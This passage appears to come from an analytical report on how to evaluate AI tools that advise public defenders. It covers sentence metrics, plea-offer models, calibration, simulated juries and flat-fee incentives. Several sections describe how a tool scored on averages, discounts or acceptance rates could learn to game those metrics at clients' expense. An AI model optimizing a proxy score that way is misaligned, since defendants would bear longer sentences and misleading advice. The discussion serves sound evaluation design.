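|---|---|---|
| Theft | 6 months | Probation |
| Drug possession | 12 months | Probation |
| Burglary | 24 months | 24 months |
| Robbery | 48 months | 48 months |
| Assault with a gun | 60 months | 60 months |
| Average among clients sent to prison | 30 months | 44 months |
| Average among all five | 30 months | 26.4 months |

No client spends longer in prison with Lawyer B than with Lawyer A, and two avoid prison entirely. But the average sentence among her imprisoned clients is 14 months longer, because it no longer includes those two clients' short sentences. Even if she took two months off each remaining sentence, her average would be 42 months, still worse than Lawyer A's. A tool trained on this average could learn to let clients with minor charges go to prison briefly, since each short sentence lowers the average.

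Average sentence length can rank lawyers differently depending on whether it includes convicted clients who were not locked up. The government report *Defense Counsel in Criminal Cases* (Harlow, 2000) covers felony defendants in the 75 largest counties in the 1990s. Among those sentenced to prison or jail, the average sentence was two and a half years for people with publicly paid lawyers and three years for people with private ones, so the publicly paid lawyers look better. But 71 percent of convicted clients with publicly paid lawyers were locked up, compared with 54 percent of those with private lawyers. Counting the rest as zero years reverses the ranking, with averages of about 1.8 years per convicted client for publicly paid lawyers and 1.6 for private ones. These figures don't adjust for differences in the cases, so they don't show which lawyers were better.

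The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information*, a website that federal judges can use today, has this problem. It shows past sentences for people with the same type of offense, offense level and criminal history category, but by default its averages and medians leave out probation. The Commission reasons that this suits a judge who has already decided on prison, and users can choose to include probation as zero months. Carlton Fields' *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed*, a critique from a law firm, gives the example of a group of tax evasion cases in which probation was the most common sentence. The median sentence was 18 months by default and 12 months with probation included. If a defense tool used the default median as its baseline, a 15-month sentence would look like a good result even though it was longer than the median with probation included.

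Leaving out probation also hides racial disparities. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023) studied more than 300,000 federal sentences and found that Black men were 23.4 percent less likely than White men to get probation, after accounting for the offense and personal characteristics it had data on. Among those sent to prison, Black men's terms were 4.7 percent longer.

To measure jail or prison time, an evaluator should count every client the tool advised and record zero for those who got none, including those whose cases ended without a conviction.

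### Comparing a sentence with past cases

Whether a five-year sentence is a good result depends on the case. A tool can judge this by finding past defendants with similar charges and criminal records, estimating the range of sentences they got, and checking where the client's sentence falls in that range. *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to do this for the defense. The researchers came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Idaho Justice Project and two universities. Courts already use software to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, and the team wanted to predict the risk that the court poses to the defendant.

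They started with 57,080 federal sentences from 2016 and 2017 and built two models. The first, a sentence model, uses facts that a judge may legally consider, such as the offense, the criminal record, any mandatory minimum and the range recommended by the federal guidelines. For each case it estimates the expected sentence and how much sentences in such cases vary. It flags a sentence as "especially lengthy" if it is above roughly this line:

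expected sentence + 1.28 × standard deviation

If sentences follow a bell curve, one in ten falls above the threshold for flagging. The threshold depends on how much sentences vary, since some kinds of case are more predictable than others. For an expected sentence of 60 months, it is about 73 months if the standard deviation is 10 months and about 98 if it is 30. In practice, the model flagged about 6 percent of sentences because it slightly overestimated the variation.

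The other model predicts who will get a flagged sentence using only facts that should not matter, such as the defendant's race, sex and education, the court district, and the party of the president who appointed the judge.

The two models differ greatly in accuracy. The sentence model explained 89 percent of the variation in sentences it had not seen before. The risk model had an AUC of 0.64, which means that for a random pair of people, one with a flagged sentence and one without, it gives the flagged person the higher risk 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People in its top fifth were about four times as likely to get a flagged sentence as those in the bottom fifth. But only 6 percent of all sentences were flagged, and the top fifth had about twice that rate, so nearly nine in ten of the people rated high-risk did not get a flagged sentence. Meyer and colleagues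 point out that the risk model's accuracy is similar to that of tools courts already use against defendants.

The 89 percent figure is also less relevant to plea advice than it seems, because the model's inputs include the final guideline range, which depends on the charges of conviction. A defense tool scored against the model would therefore get little credit for a plea to a lesser charge.

### The researchers' doubts, and what came next

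In an article on the ACLU of Florida's website, Horowitz, Lum and colleagues suggest that defenders could use the models in plea bargaining, motions to reduce a sentence and clemency requests. But Horowitz told Government Technology, "We're not so sure that this algorithm will or should be used." The tool was still a prototype, and he thought judges might not welcome being told they were likely to be biased. The team partly wanted people to apply their doubts about the tool to the software that courts use to assess defendants.

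The paper lists many problems with its approach. There is no agreed definition of a sentence that is too long, and the one-in-ten cutoff is arbitrary. Using current practice as the baseline assumes that most current sentences are reasonable, though many other countries would consider them harsh. The data contain almost nothing about plea negotiations or what a judge learned in court. Sentence length is also only part of the punishment.

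Later projects have looked for people already in prison whose sentences might be reduced. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use statistics to argue that courts in their county sentence people of their race more severely than others in similar cases. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes Redo.io, a free platform with 95,000 California prison records. A lawyer chooses which cases count as similar, ordinary software calculates the disparity, and a language model writes a report explaining it. In a test of 30 reports, human graders gave the model about 0.8 out of 1 for explaining margins of error but 0.61 for explaining the limits of the sample size. The model was small, and current ones would probably do better.

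The data omit every case that did not end in prison, and a better model would not fix that. If California resembles the federal courts, much of the disparity is in who gets probation, which these records don't cover. Courts have also been slow to consider statistical evidence. Komarla cites a state committee that found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on the merits of a statistical claim after a hearing, and two of those claims failed.

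Justice Audit, a system that began in Alabama, also searches prison records, but it can compare sentences with the law as well as with each other. *We Built an AI System to Find Unlawful Prison Sentences*, by its developer, Noah Aron, describes how it flagged a woman serving 18 years for an offense with a maximum of ten. Aron's brother, a public defender, filed a petition and got her out after more than six years. This is the developer's own account, and it gives no figure for how many of the system's flags turn out to be wrong. Still, a legal maximum is a much firmer standard than an average, because her sentence would have been illegal even if Alabama judges had given a hundred other people 18 years for the same offense.

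### When an unjust sentence looks normal

Most unfair sentences are within the legal maximum, so a tool has to identify them by comparing them with other sentences, which may be unfair too. According to *Federal Criminal Sentencing* (2023), Black defendants in federal court get sentences about 19 months longer on average, and demographic factors and elements of the sentencing guidelines account for nearly 17 of those months. A tool that adjusts for those factors and elements would treat most of the gap as expected.

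Some of the gap may reflect real differences between cases, but the facts a model adjusts for can also be biased. Meyer and colleagues cite evidence that, after a change in sentencing rules, more drug cases involved amounts just above the threshold for harsher punishment, especially when the defendant was Black or Hispanic. A model that treats the recorded weight as a neutral fact about the crime will predict a longer sentence in these cases, so the defense will get no blame for failing to challenge the weight and little credit for challenging it successfully.

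Leaving race out of the baseline does not solve this. Suppose judges in one county give Black defendants 60 months and White defendants 48 for the same conduct, and half the defendants are Black. A baseline that includes race predicts 60 months for a Black client, so a sentence of 58 counts as a success. A baseline without race predicts 54 for everyone. The tool then looks six months worse than average with each Black client and six months better with each White one, although it did the same work for both. A vendor could raise its score by selling to offices with more White clients.

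A similar question is whether to adjust for the judge. Harris and Sen found that federal judges who used to be public defenders were up to 2.5 percentage points less likely to send a defendant to prison. An evaluator comparing two tools should adjust for the judge, since a tool doesn't affect which judge hears a case. A lawyer arguing that a sentence is unjust should use a different baseline, without that adjustment, because a harsh judge may be the reason the sentence is unjust.

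### Rare long sentences, probation and worse convictions

Even with a fair baseline, the tool still needs a way to add up different kinds of punishment. Suppose a client can choose between three years for certain and a gamble with a 95 percent chance of one year and a 5 percent chance of thirty. The gamble averages 2.45 years, so a tool that minimized average time would recommend it. Many people would take the three years to avoid any chance of thirty.

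A small evaluation could miss the danger. If 20 clients took that gamble, there would be a 36 percent chance that none of them got the thirty years. The average sentence would then be one year, and the tool would look excellent. An evaluator can also report how many clients got more than ten years, but measuring a rare result takes many cases. Some developers might score the percentage change in each sentence so that a few very long sentences don't dominate the average. Cutting two months to one would then count as much as cutting twenty years to ten.

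Probation poses a different problem because there is no agreed rate for converting it into prison time. Counting it as zero months is right for measuring time behind bars, but it ignores the burden of probation itself. A tool using that score would accept five years of probation to save a client 30 days in jail. If he had a 30 percent chance of breaking the rules and then serving two years, he would spend an average of 219 days locked up, besides years of appointments and restrictions. A projection of time served could include that risk, but not how much the restrictions matter to him, and some clients would rather do the 30 days and be finished.

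A shorter sentence can also come with a worse conviction. Suppose a client can plead guilty to a felony and serve 60 days, or to a misdemeanor and serve 120. A tool that counts only days would recommend the felony plea. A developer could add a penalty in days for the more serious conviction, but no single number would suit every client. For the citizen who needed to get back to work, the right penalty might be a few weeks. For the father with the green card, it could be more than 850 days if the felony would get him deported and the misdemeanor would not.

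## Advice on plea offers

A client choosing between 60 days with a felony conviction and 120 days with a misdemeanor knows the result of each choice. More often, a client has a single offer, and the alternative is a trial he might win or lose. To advise him, a tool has to estimate how the trial would go and weigh that against the offer.

### The standard model

Economists usually compare a plea offer with the expected sentence at trial, which is the sentence the client would get if he lost, multiplied by his chance of conviction. On this view, the offer is worth taking if its sentence is shorter than the expected one. Scholars call this bargaining in the shadow of the trial, because the likely result of a trial shapes the deal even when no trial takes place.

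Suppose the prosecutor offers two years, the client has a 60 percent chance of conviction, and losing at trial would bring five years.

0.6 × 5 = 3 years

The client should accept the two-year offer, because he has a 60 percent chance of conviction at trial and would then serve five years, which averages to three. The break-even point is a 40 percent chance of conviction, because 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. If his chance of conviction were only 30 percent, the average sentence from a trial would be 1.5 years and he should refuse.

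Pretrial detention can reverse that second answer. Suppose the client with the 30 percent chance must wait in jail for a year before his trial. That year normally counts toward his five-year sentence if he is convicted, but he serves it even if he is acquitted.

0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 years

Accepting the two-year offer now means less expected prison time than going to trial, although the evidence against the defendant is as weak as before. The chance of conviction at which the two options are equal has fallen from 40 percent to 25 percent.

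The basic model also assumes that five years in prison is exactly two and a half times as bad as two. A client who would lose his job, his apartment and his marriage in the first year may feel that two years is 80 percent as bad as five. He would then rather go to trial even with a 60 percent chance of conviction, because that risk is only 60 percent as bad as a certain five years. Economists call such a person risk-seeking. A client whose mother has perhaps three years to live might lean toward the plea, because he could still see her after two years.

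The calculation also changes if the client is innocent. He may have better odds at trial, for instance if his alibi holds up, but suppose his chance of conviction is still 60 percent. To take the offer, he usually has to tell a judge that he committed the crime. If he would serve another 18 months to avoid saying so, then accepting the two-year offer is as bad for him as serving 3.5 years, which is longer than his expected sentence at trial.

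| Client | Cost of the offer | Expected cost of trial | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of conviction | 2 | 3 | Accept |
| 30% chance, free until trial | 2 | 1.5 | Refuse |
| 30% chance, a year in jail before trial | 2 | 2.2 | Accept |
| 60% chance, two years feels 80% as bad as five | 4 | 3 | Refuse |
| 60% chance, innocent, would serve 18 months to avoid a false plea | 3.5 | 3 | Refuse |

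A tool could use past cases to estimate the odds of conviction, the likely sentence and the wait for trial. But only the client can tell it how two years in prison, or pleading guilty to something he didn't do, would affect him.

### A test on 1,585 lawyers and judges

In *An Explicit Test Of Plea Bargaining In The "Shadow Of The Trial"*, Bushway, Redlich and Norris (2014) tested whether professionals reason this way. They gave 835 defense lawyers, 378 prosecutors and 372 judges an invented case about a robbery at knifepoint. They randomly varied whether the case included an eyewitness identification, a confession or a DNA match, and whether the defendant's criminal record was long or short. Each participant estimated the chance of conviction and the likely sentence after trial, then gave the lightest plea sentence they would find acceptable.

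The averages fit the model well. On average, respondents estimated a 64 percent chance of conviction at trial and a 10.2-year sentence if convicted. Multiplying each person's two estimates gave an average expected sentence of 6.75 years. The average acceptable plea was 6.1 years, about 90 percent of that.

The model was less accurate for individuals, and least accurate for judges. Under the model, if the chance of conviction rises by a tenth, say from 50 to 55 percent, the acceptable plea sentence should also rise by a tenth. Bushway and colleagues estimated that it rose by about 8 percent for defense lawyers, 12 percent for prosecutors and less than 2 percent for judges, after correcting for the habit of rounding odds to 25, 50 or 75 percent. Judges seemed to give a roughly fixed discount for pleading guilty, whatever the evidence. The researchers suggest that judges may mostly rule on trials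 where the odds are close to even, and so have little practice at adjusting for different odds.

The weakest version of the case had no eyewitness, confession or DNA match, and the defendant had a short record. The expected sentence from going to trial was 2.7 years, but respondents on average found a plea of 3.3 years acceptable. The average includes prosecutors and judges, so it doesn't show that defense lawyers would accept too long a sentence. But a tool trained to imitate the whole group's judgment would, by the model's calculation, recommend too much prison time in the kind of case where innocent clients are probably most common.

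Respondents who saw this version also disagreed widely about the odds. Their average estimate was 31 percent, with a standard deviation of 24 points, so answers of 10 percent and 50 percent were both ordinary.

The online survey involved no real clients or negotiation, and its respondents were volunteers. Two of the researchers had earlier tested the model on roughly 35-year-old records of real cases. The average plea matched the model, but individual pleas often didn't, and the estimated chance of conviction did not rise when there was a confession. *Plea Bargaining Outside the Shadow of Trial* (Bibas, 2004) had already called the model oversimplified. The model is still useful for organizing advice, because a lawyer or tool using it must state the odds of conviction and the sentence separately, but it poorly describes how any particular offer came about.

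### Offers that defendants refused

Research on the trial penalty has mostly compared people who lost at trial with people who pleaded guilty. In *Trials and Tribulations*, a review of this work, Johnson reports that sentences are typically estimated to be 15 to 60 percent longer after trial, and the odds of imprisonment two to six times as high.

Comparisons between plea sentences and sentences after trial convictions leave out defendants who were acquitted. In *Putting the Trial Penalty on Trial*, Abrams attributes much of the confusion about the trial penalty to the difference between the average sentence after a conviction and the average result of going to trial, which includes acquittals. If losing at trial brings a sentence 60 percent longer than the offer, refusing the offer still means less prison time on average when the chance of conviction is below 62.5 percent (1 ÷ 1.6). A client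 who hears only about the penalty could easily accept a bad deal.

The comparisons also leave out offers that people refused before going to trial, because few places keep records of them. Philadelphia prosecutors, for example, send and track many offers by email and do not consistently store them anywhere else, according to the Urban Institute's *Prosecutorial Discretion and Decisionmaking in Plea Bargaining in Philadelphia* (2022).

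For *A (Plea) Offer You Can Refuse*, Abrams, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) assembled the initial offers in 23,000 Philadelphia felony cases from 2012 to 2017. According to a post on the Empirical Legal Studies blog, on a page headed *CELS 2026* (2026), 87.4 percent of cases have a recorded offer. The researchers, quoted in the post, say that no other large jurisdiction has shared both accepted and rejected offers for so many cases.

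In one study, the initial plea offers that defendants rejected carried longer sentences, on average, than the defendants eventually got. This was true even of those who lost at trial. According to the usual theory, they should have received longer sentences for refusing the offer.

The finding does not mean that every client should refuse the first offer. People who accepted presumably tended to have better offers, and nobody knows what would have happened to them at trial. Many who refused may have taken a second offer later. The comparison also leaves out what a client loses while his case stays open, including any months in jail. The result may reflect ordinary haggling, in which a prosecutor starts high because he expects to come down. It may also arise because some cases weaken with time, for instance when a witness stops answering calls.

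After controlling for detailed information about the cases, the researchers also found that Black defendants got longer initial offers than other defendants. The gap was especially large for Black defendants in jail before trial. An unfairly long offer to a Black client can therefore look normal when compared with past offers, just as it can when compared with past sentences.

### What a tool would learn from completed pleas

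Court records show only the plea offers that defendants accepted. A developer who trains a tool on these records has to guess what offers the other defendants turned down, and the natural guess is that they resembled the offers similar defendants accepted. Abrams and colleagues tested this guess against the real offers and found that it can misstate the size of the trial penalty, and can even show a penalty where refusing the offer led to a shorter sentence.

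In an invented example, ten people face the same charge and have the same criminal record. The prosecutor offers five of them two years, and they accept. He offers six years to the other five, perhaps because of something in the police report that the court's database leaves out. They refuse, lose at trial and get four years each. A researcher with only the court records sees two years for pleading and four for going to trial, and concludes that the trial penalty is two years, even though the people who went to trial got two years less than they were offered.

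Suppose a tool has learned from these records that losing at trial doubles the sentence. A new client has a six-year offer and a 60 percent chance of conviction. The tool predicts 12 years if he loses, which makes the expected sentence at trial 7.2 years, so it recommends accepting the offer. If he would actually get four years like the others, the expected sentence is 2.4 years and he should refuse.

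Predicting trial sentences from trials alone could avoid the doubling error, but few cases go to trial, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that no database records. Bushway and colleagues write that using trial results to estimate what would have happened to people who pleaded guilty requires "heroic assumptions." More data of the same kind would not help, because each person either takes the offer or refuses it, and the result of the other choice never happens.

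Recording rejected offers would fix part of this. WCSJ's *One year Durham Plea Tracker Report* (2023) describes how a research center at Duke University and the Durham district attorney's office in North Carolina built a system to record plea negotiations and outcomes in felony cases. A defense office could keep its own log without the prosecutor's help. The log would need to include the date and terms of every offer, when the offer expired and what the client decided.

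Such data also become outdated. Nguyen and Ouss (2026) explain that a chief prosecutor's internal guidelines can set the terms of plea offers. The Philadelphia data end in 2017, and Larry Krasner became the city's district attorney in January 2018. A tool trained on the older offers could misjudge offers from his office, even if it had judged earlier ones accurately.

The right advice also depends on which result the client wants to avoid. In *To Plea or Not to Plea*, Abrams and Fackler used more than 300,000 observations from 15 years of North Carolina court cases and concluded that a defendant who wants the lowest chance of incarceration is generally better off rejecting a plea. A tool scored on how many clients avoid incarceration altogether could therefore learn to recommend trials in North Carolina, even to clients who mainly fear a long sentence.

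### Discounts from the first offer

A vendor might want to report how much its tool reduced plea offers. If the first offer was ten years and the client accepted five, the discount is 50 percent. This number is easy to explain and seems to measure bargaining directly.

The discount from the first offer depends heavily on where the prosecutor starts. Suppose prosecutors in one county open at ten years and settle for five, while those in the next open at four and settle for three. The tool gets a 50 percent discount in the first county and only 25 percent in the second, even though clients in the second serve two years less. If first offers in other places are as high as in Philadelphia, a tool could score well without changing any sentences, because prosecutors would come down to the sentence they wanted anyway. Prosecutors who learned how the defense office scored its tool would also have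 a reason to open higher, since they would lose nothing by doing so.

The tool could also raise the first offer. Suppose a client has enrolled in drug treatment, and his employer has promised in writing to keep his job open. If the lawyer sends the prosecutor proof of both early, the first offer may be three years. If the lawyer waits, the first offer may be five and the second three. Waiting gets the client the same sentence, or a worse one if the prosecutor loses patience, but it gives the tool a higher score.

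The evaluator needs to know what the client would have got without the tool, which is hard to determine. Scholars have a similar difficulty with the trial penalty. Grunwald, in *Distinguishing Plea Discounts and Trial Penalties*, writes that one camp sees the gap between plea and trial sentences as a coercive penalty, another sees it as a harmless discount, and a third sees no meaningful difference between a penalty and a discount. He attributes the disagreement partly to unclear concepts and partly to a lack of relevant data.

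### How far advice sways a defendant

A wrong estimate does no harm if the client ignores it. *Reject the Offer* (Henderson, Sutherland and Wilford, 2023) reports two studies, with 106 and 282 participants, on how much a lawyer's recommendation matters. Community members and college students played a guilty or innocent defendant in an interactive computer simulation, and their lawyer told them to accept or reject the plea offer.

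In the larger study, people whose lawyer advised them to accept the plea offer were more likely to plead guilty than people whose lawyer advised them to reject it. The researchers measured how willing participants were to plead guilty before and after the advice. Advice to reject changed their willingness more than advice to accept did, mainly because it swayed people who had been leaning toward a guilty plea.

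Henderson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on how people respond to an accusation of cheating, in which advice had much larger effects among the innocent. Of the innocent participants, 35 percent pleaded guilty with no advice, 4 percent when their lawyer recommended a trial, and 58 percent when their lawyer recommended the plea. The rate was 47 percent among those who got only neutral educational information, so a developer shouldn't assume that a tool is harmless because it only informs. Other experiments have found no significant effect of a lawyer's recommendation, and it is not clear why the results differ so much.

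Some innocent people plead guilty, though less often than guilty people do. Henderson and colleagues cite experiments with written scenarios in which about 20 percent of innocent participants and 75 percent of guilty ones took the plea. But participants in an experiment risk very little, while a defendant with children at home may be much more afraid of losing at trial. Nearly one in five documented wrongful convictions involved a guilty plea, but we can't infer from this what share of innocent defendants plead guilty, because the wrongful convictions that come to light may not be typical. *The Innocence Effect* (Gazal-Ayal and Tor, 2012) disputes the common belief that plea bargains often lead innocent people to plead guilty.

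Defense lawyers don't reliably keep innocent clients from pleading guilty. Penn Today's *Disentangling the influences of defense attorney plea recommendations* describes a study in which Hellgren and Kassin varied the evidence in a case and asked defense lawyers for their advice. A confession made the lawyers think the client was more likely to be guilty, but they were more likely to recommend the plea only if the jury would be allowed to hear the confession. A client's claim of innocence had little effect. This is sensible if the goal is the shortest expected sentence, but a tool trained on such advice would also learn to give little weight to a client's claim of innocence.

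Software may be more persuasive than the lawyers it learns from. Research from June 2026 found that AI systems out-persuade expert humans. Applying that finding to plea advice is an inference, since a man in jail may distrust a program that the county bought, or may trust it more than a lawyer he has met twice. But if the finding carries over, a tool that gives slightly wrong odds could do more damage than a lawyer who makes the same mistake, and it would repeat the error with every client in the office.

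Many lawyers avoid telling clients what to do. For *Demystifying the Plea Process*, Wilford, DiFava and Henderson (2025) surveyed 134 defense lawyers. Of the 113 who described how they give their view of an offer, 54 percent said they mainly set out the pros and cons, and another 15 percent refused to make an explicit recommendation. A tool could follow the same practice, but the odds it states would still work as advice. In the example with the two-year offer, odds of 60 percent would favor accepting and odds of 35 percent would favor refusing.

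How a tool presents the information also matters. In *The Anatomy of a Plea*, Bancilhon, Ottley and Jordan (2025) showed people possible trial sentences with a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of conviction and asked when they would take a plea. Without a time limit, people's choices did not differ detectably between text and charts. With only 17 seconds, they made worse choices overall, but text that described the range of possible sentences worked better than charts or text that gave only the average. The study judged choices by expected sentence, which may not be what a particular client cares about most. Still, prosecutors often set deadlines, so a tool that lawyers use in courthouse hallways should probably display a few lines of simple text.

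### Simulated juries

Advice on a plea offer depends on the chance of conviction, which is the hardest number to estimate. Some companies now sell simulated juries, in which a language model responds to the evidence as jurors of different backgrounds might. A lawyer could run a thousand of these in a morning and tell the client how many voted to convict.

*Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) compared simulated jurors with about 1,200 real people eligible for jury service. Each person read about a robbery in which another defendant had confessed, and rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find the defendant on trial guilty. Four versions of the scenario differed in how plainly the confession pointed to the defendant on trial. The researchers then gave three language models the same scenarios and each real person's demographic details,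 and asked for that person's rating.

GPT-4.1 missed the real ratings by an average of 2.52 points, Gemini 2.5 by 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.36. People differed from their group's average by 2.03 points, so someone who ignored the demographic details and always guessed that average would have been more accurate than all three models.

For plea advice, bias (consistent error in one direction) matters more than random error, because averaging many simulated jurors reduces random error but not bias. GPT-4.1 had almost no overall bias. Claude's ratings of the confession were 2.34 points too low on average, and Gemini's were 0.81 points too high. A tool that underrates evidence will tend to understate the chance of conviction and encourage clients to refuse good offers.

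These models date from 2025, and current ones may do better. Harrington and Stillwell also got more accurate ratings by training an open model on their human data. But even perfect predictions of individual jurors' ratings would not give the chance of conviction. A jury in a felony trial must be unanimous to convict. If each of twelve jurors had a 90 percent chance of voting guilty and they voted independently, all twelve would do so only 28 percent of the time. Real jurors argue and change their votes, so the true figure could be much higher. A simulation therefore has to model those arguments accurately, and also predict whether the judge will exclude the confession and whether the witness will turn up.

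Simulated juries seem more useful for finding weaknesses in a case than for predicting verdicts. If the same gap in an alibi comes up in most of the simulations, the lawyer can look for a receipt or another witness. Lawyers should not present the simulated votes to a client as odds until someone has compared such votes with many real verdicts.

### What *Frye* and *Lafler* require

The Supreme Court set minimum standards for plea advice in two 2012 cases. In *Missouri v. Frye*, the prosecutor had sent Galin Frye's lawyer two offers on a charge of driving with a revoked license. One would have let him plead guilty to a misdemeanor, with a recommended 90 days in jail. The lawyer never told Frye about the offers, and they expired. Frye later pleaded guilty without a deal and got three years in prison. The Court held that defense lawyers generally have a duty to tell clients about formal offers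 that may be favorable to them.

In *Lafler v. Cooper*, the client knew about the offer but got bad advice. Anthony Cooper had shot a woman, and the prosecutor offered to recommend a minimum sentence of 51 to 85 months. His lawyer reportedly told him that the state could not prove he meant to kill her because he had hit her below the waist. Cooper refused the offer, lost at trial and received a minimum sentence of 185 months. Both sides accepted that the advice was deficient. The state argued that a fair trial had remedied the bad advice, but the Court disagreed.

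The defendant must also show prejudice, as in *Strickland*. Here that means a reasonable probability that he would have accepted the offer, that the prosecutor would not have withdrawn it, that the judge would have approved it, and that the result would have been better for him. The Court also said in *Lafler* that a wrong prediction about a trial is not necessarily deficient work, so a lawyer can give a client badly mistaken odds and still meet the constitutional standard.

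*Frye* suggests one simple measure, the share of formal offers that the client heard about before they expired. A tool could log each offer, warn the lawyer about the deadline and record when the client got the terms. Ideally the score would be 100 percent, and an office could check the log against clients' accounts and the prosecutor's emails. The Court also suggested putting formal offers on the court record before a plea or trial. If more courts did this, researchers would also get data on rejected offers, which they now lack.

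### Acceptance rate, agreement and calibration

Besides checking that the client was told about the offer, an evaluator needs to know whether the advice was good. The rate at which clients accept offers is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor measure of that. A high rate can accompany good work, since the Philadelphia public defenders in Anderson and Heaton's study had more guilty pleas and fewer life sentences than appointed lawyers. But a tool can also raise the rate by exaggerating the chance of conviction, and the score would count every guilty plea by an innocent client as a success. Rewarding a low rate would push the tool toward bad gambles, as minimizing convictions does. Either target rewards a decision that belongs to the client, and an office with too many cases would have its own reason to prefer a high acceptance rate.

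Another option is to score the tool on how often it agrees with experienced lawyers. This can catch absurd advice, and it requires only a panel of lawyers to review old files. But the lawyers in Bushway and colleagues' survey gave very different odds for the same case, and many of those in Wilford and colleagues' survey avoid explicit recommendations, so there would often be no advice to compare with the tool's. A tool that agreed with Cooper's lawyer would have repeated his mistake. A second opinion is most useful when the lawyer is wrong, and scoring the tool on agreement would train it not to disagree in those cases.

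Calibration is the most promising of the three. A tool is calibrated if its stated odds match results, so that when it estimates a 60 percent chance of conviction at trial, about 60 in 100 such clients are convicted. This measures the forecast, not the client's decision. Two clients can get the same accurate forecast and choose differently, and the tool's score does not depend on which of them pleads guilty.

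Calibration is too easy to achieve to be the only measure. Bushway and colleagues cite an average conviction rate at trial of 75 percent in the largest American counties. A tool that gave every defendant there a 75 percent chance of conviction would be well calibrated but almost useless. Suppose half the clients really have a 55 percent chance of conviction and half have a 95 percent chance, and all of them are offered 3.5 years and would get five if convicted at trial. The break-even point is a 70 percent chance of conviction, so the tool that always predicts 75 percent would lead everyone to accept. A tool that could tell the two groups apart would show the first group that going to trial meant a shorter expected sentence.

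A Brier score can reward the better tool. It is the average squared gap between the stated chance of conviction and the result (1 for a conviction, 0 for an acquittal), so lower is better. The tool that always says 75 percent would score about 0.19, and the one that tells the groups apart would score about 0.15.

Trials are rare, so the score would also be noisy and slow to accumulate. If one case in twenty goes to trial, an office needs a thousand cases to get fifty verdicts. Even if the tool correctly estimated a 60 percent chance of conviction for each of those fifty clients, the number of convictions could easily range from 23 to 37.

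A more serious problem is that the tool's advice affects which cases go to trial. Suppose it estimates a 90 percent chance of conviction for a group of clients whose real chance is 50 percent. Most of them will take the plea, so there will be no verdicts in their cases to expose the error. The tool could overstate the odds for years and still keep a respectable score on the few cases that reach a jury.

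An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by scoring forecasts of events that happen more often than verdicts. The driver's lawyer needs to know whether the judge will exclude the pills, and judges rule on many motions to exclude evidence in cases that never reach a jury. The tool can also forecast whether the prosecutor will improve an offer by the next court date. The office should save each forecast before the client decides, so that nobody can revise it after the result is known.

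## Speed and the number of cases closed

Testing a tool's forecasts against verdicts is slow, but an office can count last month's closed cases in a few minutes. Vendors like speed because an office soon notices the time a tool saves.

Speed can mean the days from assignment to the end of a case, the hours a lawyer spends on it, or the number of cases she closes in a year. One of these can improve without the others. For example, a tool that transcribes video saves the lawyer hours but does not make the next court date earlier, and she closes more cases only if the office then gives her more clients.

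Many counties already pay for closed cases through flat fees. News from the States reports that two dozen California counties use flat-fee contracts. According to Wren Collective's *Contracted to Fail, Part 2*, these contracts pay a lump sum for an unlimited number of cases, and some lawyers in the state handle 500 to 600 a year. A lawyer with 600 cases who works 40 hours every week of the year has about three and a half hours for each.

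*The Problematic Structure of Indigent Defense Delivery* argues that flat fees encourage lawyers to close cases quickly. It is hard to measure how much this harms clients, because counties that choose flat fees may also have less money or tougher prosecutors. North Carolina provided a better test when it changed how lawyers were paid in six counties but not in the others.

### Six counties in North Carolina

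In 2016, North Carolina's legislature ordered a pilot program to test whether flat fees would make spending on appointed lawyers lower and more predictable. These lawyers had been earning $55 to $75 an hour. From June 2017, those in six pilot counties instead got a flat fee for each case closed in District Court, which mostly handles misdemeanors. Officials based the fees on the average hours lawyers had reported for each type of case, so average pay stayed about the same, but lawyers no longer earned more for working an extra hour on a case.

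Lee (2021), in *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense*, compared the six pilot counties with 74 others that kept hourly pay, using 165,526 cases from 2015 to 2019. He used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other counties from the change in the pilot counties. If the conviction rate had risen by 6 percentage points in the pilot counties and by 2 points in the others, for example, he would attribute 4 points to the flat fee. The subtraction removes the effect of statewide changes, but it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they roughly did in 2015 and 2016.

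| Result | Change under flat fees | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | +4.7 points | 11% more likely |
| Guilty plea | +4.7 points | 12% more likely |
| Conviction on the highest original charge | +4.4 points | 15% more likely |
| Dismissal of the case | −4.0 points | 7.5% less likely |
| Incarceration | +4.6 points | 37% more likely |
| Case closed on the day lawyer and client first met | +4.3 points | 36% more likely |

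Out of every hundred clients, about 50 were convicted instead of 45, and about 17 were locked up instead of 13. Lawyers reported spending 11 percent fewer hours on each case and closed cases about 27 days (25 percent) sooner, so an office that looked only at speed would have called the pilot a success. Lee found no sign that the mix of cases had changed.

The pilot did not save money either. Lee found no detectable fall in defense spending, and estimated that 211 more people a year were incarcerated in the six counties. If each served one month, their incarceration would cost about $600,000 a year. North Carolina pays for appointed counsel from the state budget, but local governments pay for the jails, so a state official who checked only the defense budget would have missed that cost.

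### How reliable the North Carolina result is

The pilot covered only six counties, and something else could have worsened outcomes there at the same time. To check this, Lee drew 1,000 random groups of six counties and calculated the effect as if each group had switched to flat fees. Few of these groups showed changes as large as those in the real pilot. The evidence was stronger for incarceration than for convictions overall.

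The figure for hours is the least certain because lawyers reported their own. Lawyers paid by the hour have a reason to exaggerate, but Lee cites a state survey in which more than 46 percent of appointed lawyers said they reported fewer hours than they worked in some cases each month, because a judge might cut their bill in open court. If flat fees ended this underreporting, the real fall in hours was larger than 11 percent. Vendors who use lawyers' time sheets to calculate time saved have the same problem. Court dates are more reliable, and they also show that cases closed sooner.

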